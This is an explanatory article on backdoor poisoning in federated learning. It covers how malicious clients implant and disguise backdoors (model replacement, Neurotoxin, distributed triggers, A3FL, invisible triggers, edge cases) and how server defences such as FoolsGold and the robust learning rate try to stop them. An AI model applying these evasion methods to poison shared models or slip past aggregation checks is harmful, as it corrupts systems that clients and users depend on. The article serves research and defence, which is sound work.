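# Backdoor defences for federated learning: robust learning rates, Bayesian filtering and how they are tested

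## Federated training and what a backdoor does to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Many clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies, each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server merges the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data that people may not want to upload, such as their photos and everything they type on their phones.

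In federated training, the server cannot check the data behind a client's contribution, so an attacker who controls some of the clients can use their contributions to plant hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the shared model. Two server-side defences work within the ordinary training loop. The robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the server's step on every parameter where too few clients agree on the direction of change. BayBFed scores each contribution using Bayesian statistics and removes the anomalous ones.

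### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers $w_t$ (the parameters). Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters $w_t^k$. It sends back the difference, the client update:

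$$\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$$

The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and begins the next round with a fresh sample of clients. The standard averaging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, the paper that introduced RLR, give a formula equivalent to

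$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t} \, \Delta_t^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$, $N_t$ is the total over the clients selected in that round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves along the average update. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that the original FedAvg implicitly fixed $\eta$ at 1.

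A single client can reverse the direction of an averaged update. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data and, for one parameter, nine of them send a change of +0.01 while the tenth sends −0.19. The average is −0.01, so the parameter decreases even though nine of the ten clients sent an increase.

An attacker can also exploit the weights $n_k$, because clients report their own dataset sizes and a malicious client can report a huge one. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, therefore give every client the same weight. Some other papers keep the weighted version, so the "FedAvg" baseline can differ slightly between papers.

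Scale varies even more. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, suggest that a realistic mobile system might have ten million users or more and sample 100 to 1,000 of them per round, so any given phone would almost never take part. In Dao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the server samples 10 of 100 clients, so each client takes part in about one round in ten.

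The server receives only the clients' updates. It can measure an update's length, its direction and the signs of its entries. The training examples and their labels stay on the client, so the server cannot confirm that the client labelled its pictures honestly or ran the prescribed training procedure.

### A backdoor, a trigger and two measures

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or feature chosen by the attacker. In an example from Ozdayi and colleagues, the model classifies small greyscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Before training, the malicious clients add a five-by-five-pixel plus sign to the top left corner of half their sandal pictures and relabel those pictures as sneakers. If the attack works, the shared model still recognises an ordinary sandal but classifies a sandal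 with the plus sign as a sneaker.

Researchers measure a backdoor's effect by main-task accuracy and attack success rate. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Ozdayi and colleagues call this rate backdoor accuracy and compute it by adding the plus sign to every sandal in the validation set. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoor attacks in which several clients cooperate, define it more broadly and add the trigger to every test input outside the target class. A 90% success rate on sandals alone is therefore not equivalent to 90% across all the other classes.

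In the sandal experiment, an unattacked model had a main-task accuracy of 93.5% and classified 1% of the triggered sandals as sneakers. Under attack, with plain FedAvg, main-task accuracy was 93.4% and the attack success rate was 100%. Accuracy on ordinary sandals was 98.5% in both runs. An operator who checked the model on clean validation data would have seen accuracy drop by 0.1 percentage points, well within the variation expected from retraining the same model.

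A clean validation set doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of its pictures has the plus sign that triggers it. To test for the backdoor directly, the operator would have to know the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to disclose. Untargeted attacks, which try to ruin the model as a whole, are easier to detect because they lower overall accuracy, as Sun and colleagues note. A server may also have no validation data. Dao and colleagues give it none in their benchmark because, they argue, collecting clean data at the server contradicts the privacy that federated learning promises.

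An attack success rate also needs a baseline. In a second experiment by Ozdayi and colleagues, the attacker tried to make the model classify handwritten 1s with a plus sign as 7s. A model trained without an attacker made that mistake on 21.1% of the triggered digits. A 20% success rate on that task is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, although it would be in the sandal experiment.

### Unequal data among clients

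Much of machine-learning theory assumes that data are IID, meaning that samples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data in federated learning are typically non-IID because the data on each person's phone reflect that person's habits and, as McMahan and colleagues stress, do not represent the population. Clients also differ in how much data they hold.

Researchers reproduce this in two ways. Some use data with natural owners: Federated EMNIST, which supplied the digits above, divides handwritten characters by the person who wrote them, and its digits come from 3,383 writers. Others take an ordinary dataset and cut it up unevenly. The usual recipe comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. For each client they draw a vector of class proportions

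$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

and then hand the client images in those proportions. The Dirichlet distribution, written Dir, is a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. The vector $p$ is the overall class mix, and the number $\alpha$ controls how closely clients follow it. When $\alpha$ is very large, every client has the same mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 in this manner among 100 clients with 500 images each.

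Later papers use the same recipe with different values. Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the backdoor literature and chose 0.5. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, lists differences between clients in labels, features and quantity, but the split by Hsu and colleagues varies only the labels. A client may get many or few cat images, but they come from the same pool as every other client's. The split therefore leaves out feature differences, such as the different ways people write a 7.

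Unequal data hurt training even when every client is honest. In the most skewed setting that Hsu and colleagues tried, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.0% for a model trained centrally. Unequal data also make defence harder, because honest updates can look unusual. A client whose images are almost all sandals, for example, sends an update that pulls the model towards sandals and differs from the rest. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, observe that honest local models tend to overfit their small datasets, drift away from the shared model and differ considerably from one another in their weights. A rule that discards unusual updates will therefore discard some honest ones, from the clients whose rare data made the federation worth building, but a more tolerant rule gives a malicious client more room to alter the model.

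### What the attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out the threat model that most later work broadly follows. The attacker controls a compromised client's training data, training procedure and settings, and can edit the finished parameters before sending them. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round, but cannot control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients. Within those limits, the attacker can implant and disguise a backdoor in many ways, such as mislabelling pictures or rescaling updates.

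Papers on defences make different assumptions about the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker control any number of clients below half and know the defence in full. Dao and colleagues give the attacker 10% of the clients and no knowledge of the server's rule. A defence that stops the second attacker may not stop the first, who can tailor each update to the server's checks.

Researchers disagree about how large a minority of clients to assume is compromised. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critique of research on untargeted poisoning, argues that the literature assumes higher percentages than occur in real deployments. The objection is strong for phones, since 10% of ten million devices is a million. Sun and colleagues, using the EMNIST digits and no defence, found that backdoors became less successful once the malicious share fell below 1%. The objection is much weaker for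 a federation of ten hospitals, where one compromised member already makes up 10%.

### Older rules for the server

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that the weakness in the ten-client example exists whenever the server combines updates by a weighted sum. One malicious participant who knows the other updates can cancel them and substitute any vector they choose. Researchers later proposed several replacements for the plain average, four of which recur as comparisons in tests of newer defences.

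The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value sent by the clients for each parameter separately. In the ten-client example it returns +0.01, and the stray −0.19 has no effect. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved error bounds for it in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assuming that all machines draw their data from the same distribution.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each client's update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and up to $f$ of them may be malicious. It keeps only the update with the lowest score. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so at most three of ten clients can be malicious, and it too assumes that honest updates are IID.

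Ozdayi and colleagues point out that both of these rules were mainly a response to attackers who want to stop the model from learning. Norm clipping with noise, which Sun and colleagues tested against backdoors, limits how much any one client can contribute. The server divides each update by $\max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert_2 / M)$, which shrinks every update longer than $M$ to length $M$, and may then add a little Gaussian noise to mask what remains. On EMNIST, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no harm to performance on the main task, while a bound of 5 needed the noise as well.

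FLAME, by Nguyen and colleagues, combines filtering, clipping and noise. It compares the directions of the clients' models pair by pair, keeps a cluster that must contain more than half of them, and discards the rest as outliers. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates it received, averages them, and adds noise in proportion to that median.

### When the server cannot read single updates

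All of this assumes that the server can see each client's update, but there are good privacy reasons to prevent that. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which of those words the user typed.

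Their remedy is secure aggregation. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a list of random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks random to the server, but the masks cancel in the total, so the server learns only the sum of the updates, which is all FedAvg needs. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a working system for phones with secure aggregation as an optional layer. It reports that several of the overheads of secure aggregation grow with the square of the number of users, which in practice limits groups to hundreds of users.

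A defence that inspects updates needs to see each client's update, not only the sum. The median, Krum and FLAME compare clients' updates with one another, and BayBFed scores them one at a time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to a sender.

Cryptography can restore some of the protection lost when updates are hidden from the server. A client can prove that its update respects a length limit without revealing the update, although in 2019 Sun and colleagues still considered doing this efficiently an open problem. *Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol with input validation, treats length limits as a practical defence to combine with hidden updates. Nguyen and colleagues go further and design a version of FLAME that runs under secure multi-party computation, which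 computes on inputs that no single party can read. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming a trustworthy server that can read every update.

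## How malicious clients implant a backdoor and hide it

An attacker who has trained a backdoor into one client's model still has to get it into the shared model and keep it there. The server averages the malicious update with honest ones, which dilutes it. In later rounds, honest clients train on data without the trigger and gradually overwrite the backdoor. The main attacks, which date from 2018 to 2024, get round these two obstacles in different ways and so leave different traces for the server to detect.

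### Dilution and model replacement

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round of plain FedAvg, so each update makes up a tenth of the average. The backdoor needs a parameter to rise by 0.05. If the one malicious client sends +0.05 and the nine honest updates roughly cancel out, the shared parameter rises by only about 0.005. To get the full change, the malicious client has to send about +0.5.

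Bagdasaryan and colleagues built an attack on this arithmetic in 2018 and called it model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ that still does well on the main task, then multiplies its difference from the shared model $w_t$ before sending it. With ten equal clients the factor is 10, and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big(10\,(X - w_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{9} \Delta_t^k\Big) = X + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9} \Delta_t^k$$

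The new shared model is the attacker's model plus a remainder from the honest clients. Near the end of training, this remainder is small because the honest clients' updates mostly cancel out.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in their tests, even on CIFAR-10, where only ten clients took part in each round. Their server divided the sum of the ten updates by 100, the total number of clients, so each update had a tenth of the weight it would have in a plain average. Smaller factors also worked, but they only partly replaced the shared model.

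Most of these experiments used semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature of the scene, so nobody has to edit the picture. The model learned to label green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall as birds. One malicious client raised the attack success rate to almost 100% in a single round, with no loss of main-task accuracy. A client that trained on mislabelled pictures but did not scale its update failed to implant the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only mislabelled pictures. These success rates come from a narrow test of 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three pictures that the attacker had not trained on.

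### Erosion by honest training

The success rate in those single-round attacks fell gradually after the attacker left. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains the decline using the example of a single weight. If the backdoor depends on that weight keeping the value the attacker gave it, and the main task also uses the weight, any later round of honest training may push it back. The chance that the backdoor survives therefore shrinks with every round.

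How quickly the backdoor fades depends on how much it overlaps with honest clients' data. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car backdoor, probably because green cars are closer to the pictures that honest clients hold. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts and found that backdoors triggered by common phrases faded sooner. In that model, 94% of the parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so honest clients rarely change the embeddings of a rare phrase.

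A backdoor tends to last much longer if attackers plant it near convergence rather than early in training. Early on, honest clients are all learning the same basic patterns, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite a backdoor quickly.

### Why a scaled update stands out

Scaling stops averaging from diluting the malicious update, but makes the update long enough to stand out. In the EMNIST experiments by Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. With 30 clients in each round, the attacker had to scale by about 30. To stay under a length limit of 3, the update could have a length of only 0.1 before scaling, which is why that limit stopped the backdoor.

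Scaling can also visibly reduce the model's accuracy. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) scaled malicious updates by different factors on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At a factor of 110, main-task accuracy fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack. It generally recovered after some rounds of honest training, but an operator tracking accuracy each round would have noticed the drop.

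Scaling does not change an update's direction, though. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that updates from honest and malicious clients alike were almost at right angles to one another, so comparing their directions pair by pair did not single out the malicious one.

### Many ordinary updates instead of one large one

An attacker can avoid scaling by sending poisoned updates of ordinary size in many rounds. Xie and colleagues call this a multiple-shot attack, rather than a single-shot attack, which uses a scaled update. The backdoor builds up as long as the malicious clients add to it faster than honest training removes it. The server cannot rely on an update's length to detect the attack, but the attacker has to take part repeatedly, which gives the server chances to compare a client's updates over time.

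How often a malicious client can take part depends on sampling. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, varied the frequency of the attack and found that less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded if training ran long enough. Xie and colleagues placed all their malicious clients in every round of the multiple-shot attack so that differences between attacks would show up quickly. This makes an attack look faster than it would be under random sampling.

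### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on backdoors use "stealthy" for three different properties. The trigger may be hard for a person to notice in the input, the malicious update may be hard for the server to tell from honest updates, or the attacker may split the backdoor among several clients so that none of them submits all of it. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

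The distinction matters because server-side defences work on updates. *Robust backdoor attack against federated learning*, a master's thesis (Chen, 2023), divides these defences into those that scale down, filter or cluster whole updates and those that handle each parameter separately. None of these methods examines images, so an invisible trigger does not by itself help an attacker get past them.

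### Triggers that people do not notice

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) concede in *FTA* that an attacker doesn't need to hide the trigger in the training data, because only the client sees those pictures. An invisible trigger helps later, when someone uses the finished model. A person who finds a misclassified picture with a plus sign in the corner may suspect tampering, but if the trigger is faint noise spread over the picture, the misclassification looks like an ordinary mistake.

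FTA therefore replaces the fixed pattern with a generator, a second neural network that produces faint noise. The trigger is "flexible" because each picture gets its own noise, and the attacker keeps training the generator as the shared model changes. Varying the noise undermines trigger inversion, a defence that reconstructs the trigger from the model by searching for one pattern that sends many different pictures to the same class. The search fails if the pictures have no pattern in common.

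Qiao and colleagues argue that a flexible trigger also makes the update less conspicuous. To learn a plus-sign trigger, a model must learn a new feature and link it to the target class, and the resulting parameter changes can allow a clustering defence such as FLAME to detect the client. FTA trains the generator so that the model's internal features for a triggered picture resemble those for real pictures from the target class. The model can then reuse existing connections, so the malicious update needs fewer unusual changes. Qiao and colleagues reported success rates above 98% in experiments covering eight defences.

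*Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the target class when using the backdoor. Its generator takes a picture and a desired class, and produces noise that steers the model towards that class. Earlier attacks usually kept such noise invisible by capping the change to each pixel. Venomancer instead penalises the overall difference between the original and altered pictures, so the generator can put more noise where people are less likely to notice it. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a per-pixel cap tight enough to hide the noise equally well cut the success rate to between 40% and 50%, while a looser cap restored it but made the noise visible.

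After 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, Venomancer's success rate was 88.08% with plain FedAvg and 71.58% with RLR, the robust learning rate. RLR therefore reduced the backdoor only moderately, and it lowered main-task accuracy considerably, from 68.48% to 56.56%. The four malicious clients were 2% of the 200 in the federation, but all four took part in every round, where they made up 20% of the 20 participants. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 2% of clients would be enough under random sampling.

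### Updates that resemble honest ones

An attacker can also make the update itself less conspicuous. Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed to do this during training, with a method they called constrain-and-scale. The malicious client minimises a combined loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

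The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on both the main task and the backdoor. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector, for example by its distance from the shared model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The client scales the result only after training with this loss. The method assumes that the attacker knows which quantity the server checks, so a server that measures something else may still catch the update.

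Several malicious clients can also split one scaled update among themselves. In the word-prediction task, five malicious clients in a round of 100 kept the lengths of their updates within the normal range and still reached a success rate of 50%.

Such disguises work because honest clients differ so much. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a shared model for 100 more rounds on CIFAR-10 when it was already 91% accurate. In that time, 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected inaccurate models would have thrown out many honest contributions.

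#### Rare inputs

Wang and colleagues studied edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in the training or test data. In their main example, malicious clients labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours. Honest clients therefore have no pictures that contradict the false label, and their training does little to erase it. Honest and malicious updates also disagree less, which makes the attack harder for the server to detect.

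Wang and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Suppose that alterations no larger than $\varepsilon$ are enough to cause the desired errors on a set of backdoor inputs $D_{\text{edge}}$. Then, under certain conditions, someone can produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs by changing one layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$, without affecting the model's answers on ordinary data. The size of the change satisfies

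$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of backdoor inputs and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's outputs for all the inputs. A small $\rho$ means that some inputs look nearly interchangeable to that layer, which weakens the guarantee. If the model is easy to fool and $\rho$ is not too small, a backdoor needs only a small change in the weights, so a short update is no proof of honesty. The conditions are demanding, however. The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires the layer's outputs for all the ordinary and backdoor inputs to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. The proof shows that a backdoor can exist in principle, and leaves open how easily federated training would reach it.

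In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, ten in each round, a malicious client took part once every ten rounds. When it kept its model close to the shared one during training, the backdoor got past norm clipping, Krum, added noise and two other robust aggregation rules. A client that trained on the mislabelled planes without controlling the length of its update usually failed against Krum. Krum strengthened the first attack, because a malicious update that it selects replaces the whole average without any scaling.

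The advantage shrinks when honest clients hold the same kind of picture with the correct label. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the edge-case pictures, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. In another experiment, they gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes. Krum excluded the attacker, but it also never selected an update from any of those ten clients.

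#### Parameters that honest clients change least

Zhang, Panda and colleagues designed the Neurotoxin attack mainly to make backdoors last. Most of the length of the honest clients' combined update comes from a small fraction of the parameters. The attacker estimates which parameters these are from the previous round's change to the shared model, and avoids changing them when training the backdoor. Later honest updates are then less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

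In tests, Neurotoxin worked best when it avoided only a small percentage of the parameters that change most during training, which left almost the whole model available to the attacker. Descriptions of the attack often suggest instead that it uses only a few parameters that change little.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds for which its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker stops. In next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with norm clipping in place, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 67. In a harder test, where the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 122.

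Honest retraining does less to remove a Neurotoxin backdoor, and the server sees less conflict between malicious and honest changes in the parameters that honest clients change most. Noise remains useful because it affects all parameters alike, including those that honest clients change little. In one test, a little noise shortened the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13, so Neurotoxin still lasted about three times as long.

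### One trigger divided among several clients

Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), for an attacker who controls several clients. The attacker cuts a trigger, such as a group of small bars in the corner of a picture, into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece. Each client trains its model to assign pictures with its own piece to the target class. No client trains on the complete trigger, but the attacker uses it on the finished model. In one example, a model classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the picture contained any single piece, but as a 2 when it contained all four pieces.

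Dividing the trigger among malicious clients is meant to evade defences that look for outliers or for clients that behave alike. Xie and colleagues tested DBA against RFA, which replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. RFA gave DBA updates more weight than those of a centralised attack, in which malicious clients train on the complete trigger, because the DBA updates were closer to the median. They also tested FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients that repeatedly send similar updates. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, DBA reached a success rate of 91.55% against FoolsGold by round 30, while the centralised attack reached 2.91%.

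FoolsGold gave each DBA client a smaller weight than it gave the centralised attacker, because the DBA clients were all training towards the same target class. Xie and colleagues suggest that DBA still succeeded because its clients' combined weight could exceed the centralised attacker's. The result therefore does not show that the DBA clients were better hidden.

The best-known figures for persistence need similar caution. In a single-shot test on MNIST, DBA still had a success rate of 89% after 50 rounds, against 21% for the centralised attack. The two attacks poisoned about the same number of pixels in total, but DBA's four clients each sent a scaled update in a separate round, while the centralised attacker sent only one, so the gap does not show whether splitting the trigger itself helps. *DBA-DFL* (2025) extends DBA to decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models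 without a central server.

### A trigger tuned to the changing model

In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that every attack they tried had a success rate of nearly 100% on the malicious client's own model, but the rate was often far lower on the shared model after averaging. With F3BA, an earlier attack that, like A3FL, optimises the trigger, it was below 20% in the first rounds. They attribute the drop to earlier attacks using a fixed trigger or tuning it to the client's current model, although the shared model keeps changing.

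A3FL tunes the trigger to withstand that change. The attacker cannot predict the next shared model, because it depends on other clients' data and on the server's rule, so the attacker prepares for an especially unfavourable one. The attacker copies the current shared model and trains the copy to label triggered pictures correctly, as a server might if it knew the trigger and wanted to remove the backdoor. The attacker then adjusts the trigger until it works on both the current model and this "unlearned" copy, and uses the adjusted trigger to poison the client's training data.

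The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten chosen at random each round, and an attack that lasted 100 rounds. A single malicious client would therefore take part about ten times. With one such client and norm clipping, A3FL had a success rate of 99.75%, while the best of four rival attacks, among them DBA and Neurotoxin, reached 13.9%. With five malicious clients, A3FL's success rate was still above 80% 1,000 rounds after the attack ended, while the rival attacks' rates soon fell below 50%.

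With A3FL, the server thus has fewer malicious updates to detect, and honest training may no longer remove the backdoor within a few hundred rounds. A3FL does nothing special to disguise the updates, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe its clients as about as stealthy as those of other attacks that optimise the trigger.

It is less clear how much the unlearned copy contributes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues varied the weight the attacker gives it, including zero, which removes the copy. With norm clipping, the success rates differed by only about 0.5 percentage points across these weights. In that setting, most of the immediate success seems to come from tuning the trigger to the current shared model, although the copy may still affect how long the backdoor lasts.

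## How learning-rate defences work

Plain FedAvg applies one server learning rate, $\eta$, to every client and every parameter. Learning-rate defences vary this rate, by client in FoolsGold and by parameter in RLR. Neither needs a validation set or knowledge of the trigger. FoolsGold treats close agreement between clients as a sign of an attack, whereas RLR treats disagreement as one.

### A rate for each client: FoolsGold

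*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker creates in bulk. The paper demonstrated the attack on a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding all the pictures of one digit. One sybil that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of the 1s in the test set. Two sybils raised that to 96.2%, because they outweighed the only honest client that had any 1s.

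Fung and colleagues assume that sybils work towards one malicious goal, so that over the whole of training their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server sets the rates as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Any one update is noisy because it comes from a small random batch of data, and the sum gives a steadier picture of the client's direction.
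2. For every pair of clients $i$ and $j$, it computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of their sums, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It records each client's highest similarity to any other client as $v_i$.
3. It "pardons" honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$. A sybil resembles its fellow sybils even more closely than it resembles the honest client, so the honest client's score shrinks.
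4. It computes a raw rate $a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all the rates by the largest, so that at least one client keeps its full weight.

A last step pushes middling rates towards the extremes. The server replaces each $a_i$ with

$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$$

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the value Fung and colleagues used, a rate below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a rate above about 0.62 becomes 1.

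Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to an honest client. Pardoning cuts the honest client's score from 0.3 to 0.1, so the raw rates are 0.1 for each sybil and 0.9 for the honest client. Dividing by the largest rate gives 0.11 and 1, and the last step turns these into 0 and 1. The server then multiplies each update by its client's rate and adds the result to the model.

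Sybils can try to look different by having one add random noise to its update and another subtract the same noise, which leaves their combined effect unchanged. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parameters that most affect the model's output. In a test on MNIST, the attack worked when the server compared all the parameters and failed when it compared the most influential 10% or fewer.

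FoolsGold works well against large groups of sybils. It stopped an attack by 990 sybils on a system with ten honest clients. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), the same researchers tested it against a backdoor triggered by a single white pixel. FoolsGold withstood nine malicious clients but performed worst when there was only one.

#### When similarity misleads

FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble each other, so it cannot tell a lone attacker from an honest client. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that discards the most distant updates and averages the rest. The combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time, which neither defence did by itself.

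FoolsGold can also fail when honest clients resemble one another as closely as sybils do. If every client's highest similarity is 0.9, every raw rate is 0.1, and dividing by the largest rate gives every client full weight, including the attackers. If only a few honest clients have similar data, the server may treat them as sybils. In one test on network-intrusion records, it penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

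The evidence conflicts on whether FoolsGold works when honest clients have similar data. Fung and colleagues varied how much the clients' data overlapped, up to fully IID data, and the attack never succeeded more than 1% of the time. Ozdayi and colleagues report attack success rates against FoolsGold of 100% on IID Fashion-MNIST and 98.5% on Federated EMNIST, which they attribute to the similarity of honest clients' data.

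Other differences between the tests may matter more. Fung and colleagues set five sybils against ten honest clients, and all of them took part in every round. *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, by Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, modelled its experiments on those of Ozdayi and colleagues. Its Fashion-MNIST test had ten clients, only one of them malicious, and FoolsGold was never meant to handle a single attacker. On Federated EMNIST, the server sampled 1% of the clients in each of 500 rounds, so a typical client took part about five times and left little history to compare.

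### Voting with signs

RLR grew out of sign aggregation, which Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, proposed partly to save bandwidth. Each client sends only the sign of each change, and the server follows the majority. Ozdayi and colleagues write the federated version as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \,\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{k \in S_t} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_t^k)\Big)$$

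where sgn replaces every positive entry with +1 and every negative entry with −1. All parameters move by the same distance $\eta$, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge change. A client that sends −0.19 against nine others that send +0.01 simply loses by nine votes to one.

Bernstein and colleagues bound the probability that the vote on parameter $i$ goes the wrong way. With $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious and fewer than half, it is at most

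$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2m/n)\,\sqrt{n}\,S_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the size of the true gradient for that parameter divided by the noise in the clients' estimates of it. If $S_i = 1$ and a fifth of the clients are malicious, the bound is about 5% for 1,000 clients and 53% for 10. As $S_i$ approaches zero, the bound exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee.

A backdoor can exploit sign aggregation through parameters that barely affect the main task. Honest clients' votes on these parameters are close to random, so a few coordinated clients can swing the result. The server then takes a full step, however narrow the majority. In tests by Ozdayi and colleagues, backdoors under sign aggregation had success rates of 100% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.8% on Federated EMNIST.

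### The robust learning rate

Ozdayi and colleagues keep the vote but require a clear margin. They conjecture that honest updates move the model towards $w_{\text{hon}}$, which does well on the main task, while malicious updates move it towards $w_{\text{adv}}$, which does well on both the main task and the backdoor. If these points differ, the honest and malicious updates will most likely push at least some parameters in opposite directions. Attacks such as Neurotoxin and edge-case backdoors are designed to keep this conflict small.

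For each parameter $i$, the server adds up the signs of the clients' changes and compares the size of the total, $V_i$, with the learning threshold $\theta$:

$$V_i = \Big|\sum_{k} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{t,i}^k)\Big|, \qquad \eta_i = \begin{cases} +\eta & \text{if } V_i \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{if } V_i < \theta \end{cases}$$

It then multiplies the ordinary weighted average by these rates, parameter by parameter:

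$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} + \eta_i \, \bar\Delta_{t,i}$$

Here $\bar\Delta_{t,i}$ is the weighted average of the clients' changes to parameter $i$. The threshold test uses an absolute value, so a strong vote to decrease a parameter counts as much as a strong vote to increase it. On disputed parameters, the formula keeps the size of the learning rate and reverses its sign, although *FedBAP* (2025), a paper on a later defence, describes RLR as shrinking the rate.

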